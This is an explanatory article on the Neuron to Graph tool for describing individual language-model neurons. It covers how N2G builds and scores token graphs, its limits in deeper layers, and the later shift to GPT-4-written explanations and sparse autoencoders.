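# Neuron to Graph (N2G) and the fate of neuron-level explanation in language models

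## Explaining a neuron, and the hackathon project that became N2G

Neuron to Graph (N2G) is a software tool that describes what a single neuron inside a language model responds to. It starts from texts on which the neuron is highly active, identifies the words in them that matter, and joins those words into a small graph. Given new text, the graph predicts which words the neuron will be active on, and a researcher can check those predictions against the neuron's actual activity. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) offered the tool in *N2G* as a less laborious alternative to the manual work that neuron research then required. That research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks into something a person can follow.

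### Neurons and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and update it layer by layer. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between them process each token's vector separately and hold about two thirds of the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training.

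A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, still use the word in that sense. In the plainest design each neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. If r is the token's current vector, the neuron computes

a = f(w_in · r)

and adds a × w_out to the token's vector. The product w_in · r measures how strongly r points in the direction that the input weights pick out. The activation function f passes large positive values through almost unchanged and flattens most negative ones to zero or close to it. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token, one number per neuron per token. Researchers say that a neuron fires when a passes a threshold they have chosen.

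The parameters specify the model completely, but understanding them requires knowing what the activations represent. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables stand for. Their team at the AI company Anthropic had earlier avoided this problem in models made only of attention layers, by rewriting the model so that the intermediate activations no longer appeared. The non-linear function f prevents this in MLP layers, so those layers remained a major obstacle to understanding whole models.

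The motive was safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped that understanding the internal structures behind a model's outputs would let people address safety problems more systematically and anticipate new ones. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a longer second paper on the tool, raises the possibility of finding the neurons behind toxic text and switching them off, but warns that removing one neuron may do little if the model spreads toxicity over many.

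### Reading examples by hand

In 2022 a common way to interpret a neuron was to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activated the neuron most strongly (its top-activating examples), and look for a theme. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had worked on the *Softmax Linear Units* paper while at Anthropic, built the website Neuroscope for this purpose. It has a page for each neuron in a range of models, showing the 20 passages that activate that neuron most.

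Elhage and colleagues turned the habit into a measured procedure. For each neuron, one of the authors spent one to two minutes reading about 20 snippets of a few paragraphs each, with the tokens where the neuron fired shaded red. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. About 35% of the neurons in ordinary transformers passed.

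Even a look this quick takes too long to repeat for every neuron in a model. Foote and colleagues tested N2G on a small model with six MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, 18,432 in all. At one to two minutes per neuron, a person would need roughly 300 to 600 hours to form a first guess about them all. Confirming a guess takes far longer. Elhage and colleagues point to work on vision models in which researchers devoted two papers and seven lines of evidence to a handful of neurons that detect curves.

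The guess can also be wrong without the examples revealing it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among Quora questions, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have formed a clear and confident explanation of the neuron.

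Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had activated a neuron most strongly or been drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, against 14% of the random ones, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how narrow each collection is. BERT places similar sentences near one another, and each collection occupies its own region of the model's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and similar. Randomly chosen directions gave patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

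Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output vector, whereas N2G deals with hidden units inside MLP layers. In an MLP layer, the function f usually acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect the model's concepts to line up with neurons. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the output vector, so their experiment does not show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions. The risk of being misled by narrow text applies to both kinds of unit, though, and drawing the examples from the model's own training data, as Neuroscope does, removes only part of it.

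Elhage and colleagues later grew more pessimistic about their own measure, for a different reason. Top examples show what a neuron responds to when it activates strongly. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with one theme in its top examples would usually keep to that theme at lower activations, but further experiments made them doubt it.

Collecting the texts that activate a neuron is possibly still the most frequent approach, according to Gerstner and Schütze, but it can miss patterns in newer models. Many of these use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights and multiply the results. Either factor can be positive or negative, which makes four combinations of signs. In the last layer of the model OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron whose weights link it to the word "again". Its largest positive activations had no visible theme, but when both factors were negative,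 the neuron fired where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". Those activations are much smaller, so a list of the highest ones would have missed them.

### Polysemantic neurons and SoLU models

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single thing. Elhage and colleagues describe a vision-model neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The language model that Foote and colleagues studied contains a neuron that fires on variations of the Dutch phrase *de betrokken*, of the English "a fun, over the top", and of the Swedish *kollegers berättigade*. A polysemantic neuron may still track one real property that the person reading the examples does not recognise.

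Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is Dutch". According to the hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, but they seldom appear together because most features are absent from most texts. The model therefore gains more from the extra features than it loses from the interference.

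People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths A and B. If one neuron's activation is A + B and the other's is A − B, both neurons respond to both features. But because the layer has as many neurons as features, adding or subtracting the two activations recovers A and B, up to a factor of two. Superposition would mean packing three or more features into those two neurons, and then no change of coordinates could give each feature its own axis. In 2022 there was little direct evidence for superposition, and Elhage and colleagues admitted that researchers often treated it as the default mainly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives.

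Their own response was to change the model. They replaced the usual activation function with one that discourages many neurons from firing at once, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of input values for all the neurons in a layer. The softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest values taking most of the total. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature loses most of its strength if it is spread thinly over many neurons but not if it relies on one, which encourages the model to give features their own neurons during training.

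In blinded comparisons on models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed the two-minute test rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. SoLU alone also made a model perform like one 30 to 50% smaller. An extra step that rescales the layer's output restored the lost performance. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it did so partly by letting superposition back in through small activations, which would mean that SoLU makes some features easier to interpret and others harder.

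These models were still an obvious place to start for someone building a tool to describe neurons. More of their neurons have a single describable function, and Neuroscope already supplied the top examples, which makes the models an easy test. In the longer paper, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that N2G may capture less of a neuron's behaviour in ordinary transformers, where polysemantic neurons are more common.

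### The hackathon entry

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held *The Interpretability Hackathon* online and at several local sites from 11 to 13 November 2022, as part of the Alignment Jam series. Nanda and Apart's Esben Kran hosted and judged it. About 70 people submitted 25 projects, and Alex Foote's *Investigating Neuron Behaviour via Dataset Example Pruning and Local Search* was one of the winners.

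Foote's program took a passage that strongly activated a neuron, extracted the core sentence, and removed words one by one until it had the shortest text that still produced a similar activation. Foote called this text a Minimal Activating Example. The program then used BERT to propose likely substitutes for each word in it and measured the neuron's activation on each variant. Some variants kept the activation high and others eliminated it, a contrast that a list of top examples cannot show.

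The published illustration is neuron 1794 in layer 3 of an eight-layer SoLU model. These are some of the variants:

| Text given to the model | Activation |
|---|---|
| `.](bjc201256f1){#}` | 2.90 |
| `.](bjc201256f1)fig1` | 2.90 |
| `(bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.04 |
| `#bjc201256f1){#fig1` | 0.05 |
| `.](thumb){#fig1` | 0.02 |

The text looks like part of the markup that places a figure in a scientific article, with the name of an image file in the middle. Removing the full stop and square bracket at the front reduces the activation from 2.90 to 0.04, and replacing the file name with "thumb" reduces it to 0.02. The neuron seems to activate strongly only when a certain kind of name follows the bracket, which would be hard to spot in full passages of about a thousand tokens.

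Nanda praised the project as a natural and valuable addition to top-activating examples, one he had not thought of, and liked that it ran automatically. His main criticism was that trimming or swapping words after the token where the neuron peaks is meaningless. The model reads from left to right, so the activation at position 5 depends only on tokens 0 to 5. In the table, changes after the file name left the activation at exactly 2.90, as expected if the peak came before them. Those variants could be mistaken for evidence that the neuron fires regardless of the ending, even though the ending could not have affected its peak.

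Nanda also offered to discuss turning the program into a sturdier tool, and both judges became Foote's co-authors. They wrote the April 2023 paper with Ioannis Konstas and Fazl Barez and published it through a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The new version first discards the text after the peak. It also adds the graph itself and the test of its predictions, which the hackathon entry lacked.

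The longer paper followed in May, with Shay Cohen of the University of Edinburgh as a sixth author. The workshop paper had scored 50 random neurons from each layer. For the longer paper, Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in the model and compared the graphs' predictions with those of two simple lookup tables. They also made the graphs searchable by token, so a researcher could find every neuron that fires on a given token in a given context.

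## How N2G builds a graph from a neuron, and how well the graph predicts it

N2G builds each graph from a neuron's top passages on Neuroscope. In one graph that Foote and colleagues published, a layer 1 neuron fires on "except" when any of several words, including "everyone", comes before it. The phrase "everyone except" can illustrate every step, though the activations in the example are invented.

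### Building the graph

N2G first prunes the passage. It finds the pivot token, the one with the highest activation, and discards everything else. It then puts the earlier tokens back one at a time, from right to left, and measures the activation on the pivot after each addition. It stops once the pivot has regained at least half of its original activation. Suppose the neuron reaches 4.0 on "except" in the full passage but only 0.8 on "except" alone. Putting back "everyone" raises the activation to 3.0, so N2G stops and keeps "everyone except".

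Next, N2G replaces each context token in turn with a meaningless padding token and calculates how much the neuron depended on it:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ original activation)

Both activations are on the pivot, and the original is the one in the pruned text. If masking "everyone" reduces the activation from 3.0 to 0.6, its importance is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.80. In the workshop paper, Foote and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.75 worked well, so "everyone" counts as important. (Their longer paper prints the fraction upside down. With these numbers that would give −4, so the workshop formula must be the intended one.)

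Ten passages cannot contain every phrase that activates a neuron, so N2G generates more. It masks each important token and asks DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, for likely replacements. DistilBERT uses the text on both sides of the gap, which helps it make plausible suggestions. To keep bad suggestions out of the graph, N2G runs the new phrases through the model under study and keeps only those on which the pivot's activation is at least half of what it was in the pruned text. The threshold in this example is 1.5, so N2G would keep "everybody except", at 2.4, and discard "something except", at 0.9.

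The surviving phrases go into a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. N2G enters them backwards, with the pivot at the top and the nearest context token below it. Where a context token falls short of the importance threshold, N2G enters an "ignore" node, a wildcard that matches any one token. Suppose a second passage yields "everyone here except", with an activation of 2.8, and masking "here" makes almost no difference. The tree now has three paths:

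```
except
├── everyone ................ 0.75
├── everybody ............... 0.60
└── (any token) ── everyone . 0.70
```

The number at the end of each path is the activation for that phrase divided by the neuron's highest activation in the training data, which is 4.0 in the example. For display, N2G removes the wildcards and merges identical tokens at the same depth. It colours the pivot tokens red and the context tokens blue, with brighter shades for stronger activation or greater importance.

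To predict the activation on a token in new text, N2G checks whether that token is at the top of the tree. If it is, the program works backwards through the text while moving down the tree. If the text matches a complete path, the prediction is the number stored for that path. Otherwise, it is zero. When several paths match, the workshop version uses the number from the longest path, and the later version uses the highest number.

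In "she thanked everyone except Tom", the graph predicts 0.75 on "except" and zero on every other word. "She thanked everyone there except Tom" matches the path with the wildcard and gives 0.70. "She thanked everyone at work except Tom" gives zero because the tree has no path with two words between "everyone" and "except", though the real neuron might well fire on all three sentences.

### The test against two lookup tables

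Foote and colleagues randomly split each neuron's top 20 passages in half, built the graph from ten and tested it on the other ten. They counted the neuron as firing on a token if its activation there exceeded half the neuron's maximum in the training data. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on a single Tesla T4 graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

Neuron to Graph scores its graphs only on firings. Neurons fire on so few tokens that a useless graph, one that never predicted a firing, would be right on almost every token.

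For comparison they built two lookup tables from the same ten passages. The token lookup stores the highest activation seen on each token and ignores context, so it would predict a firing on every "except". The 5-gram lookup stores each token along with the five tokens before it and predicts a firing only when the whole sequence recurs. The averages for each layer were:

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | 5-gram lookup F1 |
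|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the method predicts. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Foote and colleagues computed F1 for each neuron and then averaged, so N2G's F1 in the table is lower than the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall.

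The lookup tables have opposite weaknesses. In layer 0, the token lookup has a recall of 0.89 but a precision of only 0.45, because it predicts firings in the wrong contexts. The 5-gram lookup has a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.13. N2G keeps most of the token lookup's recall and has much higher precision. Its precision never comes close to the 5-gram lookup's, though, which Foote and colleagues take as a sign that the graphs miss some of the context the neurons depend on.

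Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why neither precision nor recall is enough for such a comparison. If a neuron fires on pictures of pets, the explanation "animals" is too broad but gets perfect recall, and "dogs" is too narrow but gets perfect precision. To find scores that catch both errors, they took correct explanations and either deleted half of the labels at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, and F1 was one of five, out of the 18 they tried, that reliably did. On F1, N2G beats both tables in every layer, but its lead over the better one shrinks from 0.21 in layer 1 to 0.09 in layer 5.

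### Why the scores fall with depth

For the average neuron in layer 5, about six in ten of the firings the graph predicts do not happen. The workshop paper had reported the same decline in its smaller sample, with F1 falling from 0.74 to 0.42.

Part of the reason is that later neurons depend on more context. Foote and colleagues took 100 neurons from each layer, removed the earlier tokens step by step, and measured the activation on the pivot. It fell more gradually in later layers, so tokens further back still mattered. For single neurons, the activation usually changed in jumps. One neuron in layer 4 depends on the words "category: reptiles" and on the token "idae", which ends the scientific names of many animal families, such as Gekkonidae for geckos. That token can be at almost any distance from the pivot, and the activation jumped wherever it occurred.

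Later neurons also respond to more abstract things, which many different words can express. A graph from layer 0 typically has a few pivot tokens and needs at most one earlier word, while one graph from layer 3 has long, branching contexts that all concern software licensing. Ten passages cover a smaller share of the possible wordings for the layer 3 neuron. The recall of the token lookup also falls, from 0.89 to 0.81. Because the lookup ignores context, some of the tokens that activate later neurons must be missing from the ten passages.

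Newer work on other models supports this. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) devised a formal language for describing what activates a unit. It can specify an exact string, any form of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring") or any member of a category (red, blue and other colours), and can limit each to a context such as politics. The researchers had a language model write descriptions for 1,000 units in each layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions were longer in deeper layers and relied more on categories. N2G has only exact strings and wildcards, so it would need a separate branch for every colour. The units were latents of sparse autoencoders (separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units), so the result applies to neurons only by analogy.

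In the table, the recall of the 5-gram lookup rises from 0.13 in layer 0 to 0.26 in layer 5. Foote and colleagues suggest that later neurons need longer and more specific contexts, which five tokens capture better. However, the lookup can succeed only if the same six tokens occur in both halves of the data. Some later neurons probably fire on stock text, such as licence terms, that recurs word for word across their top passages. If so, the test in those layers partly measures whether a method has memorised that text.

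### Searching and comparing the graphs

Because the graphs are data, a program can search them. Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as a pivot. They found many neurons that fire on repeated tokens, including one that fires on a wide range of unrelated tokens if they are in a repeating sequence, such as "ab...ab". Language models predict better when they can reuse patterns from earlier in the text. Researchers had already traced part of this ability to attention heads that raise the probability of "c" after "abc...ab", and the neuron appears to be part of the same behaviour.

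The search worked, but a person had to supply the explanation. The graph lists only particular tokens with their contexts, and N2G cannot represent the rule "any token that has occurred before". The graph would predict nothing for a repeated pair that is not on the list.

A second program compared every pair of graphs and found 60 pairs, out of roughly 170 million, that shared more than 90% of their pivot tokens and more than 90% of their context tokens. In one pair, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 have identical graphs. Foote and colleagues suggest that superposition may have spread a feature over several neurons, or that the model may have spare copies of important features because it was trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random. They also describe the two neurons' behaviour as identical, but the matching graphs don't establish that. The average F1 is 0.65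 in layer 1 and 0.38 in layer 4, so the graphs could easily miss differences between the neurons.

The neuron that fires on Dutch, English and Swedish phrases has a graph in three disconnected parts, one for each language. This makes the polysemanticity easy to see, and Foote and colleagues think it could make such neurons easier to interpret, though they say this needs more testing. A split graph alone is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because N2G compares only tokens. A neuron that responded to a single idea would also get a split graph if its top passages expressed that idea in unrelated words.

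N2G seems to do best on neurons that track the form of a text. A search for import statements, the lines in which a program loads outside code, found neurons in layer 2 for the basic syntax in Go and Python and one in layer 4 for the names of common Python packages. Foote and colleagues speculate that a neuron like the one in layer 4 could be built from earlier neurons that each detect one package. This would be a simple circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a computation, but they did not check whether the model contains it.

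### Limits that Foote and colleagues acknowledge

Foote and colleagues note in the workshop paper that the test covers only the text that activates each neuron most. This probably makes the graphs look better than they are. Every test passage comes from the neuron's top 20, so a token like "except" is more likely to appear in the right context there than in ordinary text, and false alarms are rarer. Oikarinen and colleagues measured a related effect on correlation, another score that passes their checks. When they drew half of the sample from the most activating inputs, the share of neurons for which the score penalised an overly broad explanation fell from almost 100% to about 60%. N2G's test is less skewed, because each passage also contains hundreds of tokens on which the neuron is quiet. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied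 an improved N2G to autoencoder latents and avoided the problem by sampling activations at random. They still judged that it could capture only very simple patterns.

Foote and colleagues also name the small number of passages and the reliance on exact tokens as things to improve. Foote returned to both problems in a single-author paper, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024), which collected up to 100 strong examples for each neuron in GPT-2 small. For one neuron, examples of its main behaviour outnumbered those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. Ten examples drawn at random from such a collection would miss the second behaviour about four times in five.

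To group the examples by meaning, Foote multiplied each entry of the token's vector by the neuron's matching input weight and kept the list of products, which the neuron would add up. Two passages that activate the neuron for the same reason should have similar lists even if they share no words. In the neurons Foote examined, the clusters grouped different wordings of one concept. The method still used N2G's importance measure, but only to highlight tokens for the reader.

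Using a small SoLU model also favours N2G. Foote and colleagues expect the problems in the later layers to become more prominent in larger models.

### Limits that follow from the design

N2G masks one token at a time and treats a token as important only if masking it removes at least three quarters of the activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 on a phrase with two context words, and masking either word reduces it to 1.5. Each word then has an importance of 0.5, so N2G replaces both with wildcards. The resulting path predicts that the neuron will fire on the pivot after any two words, although the neuron depends on both of the originals. Such errors would lower precision but not recall, and precision does fall more with depth than recall does, by 0.29 against 0.16. Foote and colleagues mention that the graphs may over-generalise, but they did not measure how often this error occurs.

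Each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so wildcards also fix the distance between tokens. The reptile neuron in layer 4 would need a separate path for every distance at which "idae" might occur. N2G removes the wildcards from the drawn graph but keeps them in the tree that makes the predictions. Foote and colleagues present this neuron's graph as showing the important tokens without the varying distance between them, but that is true only of the drawing, so readers can easily think the graph is more general than it is.

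N2G starts from a neuron's highest positive activations, so it would miss much of what a gated neuron does. In the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze examined, 67.7% of the activations are of one negative type, and the strongest of these tend to come just before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead". N2G would instead build its graph from examples like the neuron's two highest positive activations, which are on "door" and the end of "volcanoes".

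Even a perfect graph would describe only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that activates on sentences about business and competition and makes words about war more likely. Its inputs and its effect on the output together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

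Researchers compared descriptions based on activating text with descriptions based on output, for both neurons and autoencoder latents. In one test, they amplified a neuron or latent while the model wrote, and a second model had to match the description to the resulting text. Descriptions based on output usually did better on this test, while those based on activating text did better at predicting what activates the neuron or latent, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two generally worked best. The output-based method that needs the least computation multiplies a neuron's output weights by the matrix that the model uses to turn vectors into word scores. It needs far less computation than building a graph.

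This could matter most in the later layers, where the graphs are weakest. Elhage and colleagues found that features in late layers often turn abstract concepts back into particular tokens, so a late neuron may have a simple effect even when its triggers are too varied for a graph to capture.

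## Polysemantic neurons and the move to sparse autoencoders

In May 2023, the same month as the longer N2G paper, a team at OpenAI released written explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 both wrote and tested the explanations. Like N2G, the method starts from strongly activating text and ends with predictions that a researcher can check, but it describes each neuron in words.

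### Explanations written by GPT-4

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and picked the five that activated each neuron most strongly. They showed GPT-4 those excerpts with the activation on every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of some new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

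OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its neuron explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran the method with a cheaper simulator model, and randomly chosen neurons scored about 0.12 on average. They suspected that the format was part of the problem, because the original prompt puts a number after every token. When they used plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, the score for explanations by the weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.12, but the score for those by GPT-4 hardly changed.

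Even explanations with high scores were often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanations of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. Each explanation was tested on sentences containing the things it named and on other sentences in which the neuron fired. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron was explained as firing on days of the week, but it did not fire on "Thursday" and did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

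An explanation can get a high score and still fail this test because the score is based on only ten excerpts, five strongly activating and five random. Suppose an explanation names "2000" and "2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". Five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake will rarely lower the score. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the explanations implied. For a neuron said to represent years, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is", swap in the neuron's activation from a prompt about a different year, and see whether the answer changed accordingly. Such swaps had little or no effect.

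A written explanation such as "text about software licensing" can cover wordings for which N2G would need hundreds of branches. But graphs are easier to search, as Foote and colleagues pointed out, because a program can match tokens instead of judging what an explanation means. A graph also predicts activations directly, whereas a written explanation needs a second language model to turn it into numbers. Neither paper shows which method describes neurons better, because the N2G paper reports F1 on a small SoLU model and the other reports a correlation on GPT-2 XL.

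### Why a better description might not help

Both methods assume that a single neuron is worth describing. If superposition is common, it may not be. Suppose a layer uses two neurons for three features, A, B and C:

| Features in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The explanation "A or C" would perfectly predict when neuron 1 fires, but someone who saw it fire would not know which feature was in the text. They would need both neurons' activations to tell. Even then, text containing both A and B would produce the same activations as text containing C, though this ambiguity does little harm to the model's performance if A and B rarely occur together.

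A good N2G score does not show that a neuron is a sensible unit of analysis. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) show a neuron that fires on six unrelated phrases. N2G could give this neuron a graph with six branches, which might predict its activations very well.

It was less clear how often this happens in real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier paper from Anthropic, had shown that small artificial networks can learn to store features in superposition if each feature is rare in the training data. In such networks, the most important features tend to get their own neurons, while rarer features share neurons.

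Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same thing in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's activations, and limited the number of neurons each probe could use. If one neuron is enough to predict the property, the model may have a neuron dedicated to it, but if several are needed, the property is probably spread across them.

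Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties. In early layers, they found that many features were represented by combinations of neurons, each of which fired on many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code, though they said they had no method that could prove a neuron monosemantic. N2G scored best in the earliest layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the most superposition. The two results are consistent, because N2G is good at capturing short, fixed phrases whether or not the phrases have anything in common.

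Anthropic had meanwhile lost interest in training models to have more interpretable neurons, as it had done with SoLU. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why neurons can become polysemantic with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or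 about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. This weakens the case for superposition a little, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and searched its activations for features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) had presented the same approach a few weeks earlier. Both teams trained a second, much simpler network to take in the model's activations on a token and reproduce them.

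Let x be the list of activations in one layer on one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for each latent:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

Here w_i holds the latent's input weights, b and c_i are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one direction d_i per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation:

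x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few latents on any one token, and λ sets how much that matters. Each d_i has length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. (Cunningham and colleagues used a slightly simpler version, without b and with the same weights in both halves.)

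The penalty allows an autoencoder to separate features in superposition. In the table above, the activations (1, 1) could mean C or A and B together. Latents for A and B, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A latent for C, with direction (0.71, 0.71), can reproduce the activations alone with an activation of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours C, which is the right interpretation as long as A and B rarely occur together.

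The autoencoder learns its latents without supervision, and they are not guaranteed to be the units the model uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly as they varied λ, with no bend in the curve to indicate a best setting. They saw this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

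### Comparing latents with neurons

Cunningham and colleagues applied OpenAI's scoring method to Pythia-70M, a small open model, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. In each layer they compared 150 latents with equal numbers of random directions, individual coordinates of the activation vector, and directions found by two standard statistical techniques. The latents scored far higher on average in the early layers. By layer 4 they were level with the better of the two techniques, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Individual scores varied widely. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the one that scored 0.55 responds to the letter W and words that begin with it.

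Most of these results concern the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, whose coordinates are not neurons in the sense used by N2G. In MLP layers, many latents were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others never activated. In an autoencoder with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score. Outside the early layers, the active latents therefore did not outnumber the neurons, so the experiment could not show that there are more features than neurons.

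Bricken and colleagues studied MLP neurons directly, in a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion samples of the layer's activations, and reset latents that had stopped activating. They focused on one autoencoder with 4,096 latents.

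Their most detailed example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The team also trained a second model from a different random starting point, and its autoencoder contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original latent.

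No neuron in the model responds to Arabic script as the latent does. Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script in every neuron's top 20 examples and found it in only one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Researchers using a tool that starts from top examples, as N2G does, would have had almost no chance of discovering that the model represents Arabic script.

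Bricken and colleagues chose this latent and a few others because simple rules can identify the text they respond to, so these examples do not show what a typical latent is like. The Arabic latent also matches Arabic script less closely than the headline figures suggest. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are in Arabic script. In the random examples the team examined, it did not fire on the common prefix "al-" ("the"), but a different latent did.

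### N2G on autoencoder latents

OpenAI revived N2G in June 2024 because of a flaw in its own method. Leo Gao, who worked on both that method and the 2024 project, had found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it fires on every "stop" still got a high score, because the score depends mostly on recall. Gao and his co-authors expected such errors to become more serious as autoencoders grew and their latents became more specific. Measuring precision would expose these errors, but doing so with GPT-4 as the simulator was extremely expensive.

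Finding where a graph predicts that a latent will fire takes very little compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues therefore accepted a less expressive kind of explanation so that they could measure its precision. They built each graph from up to 16 activations, drawn at random from all the times the latent was active, and used another 16 to measure recall.

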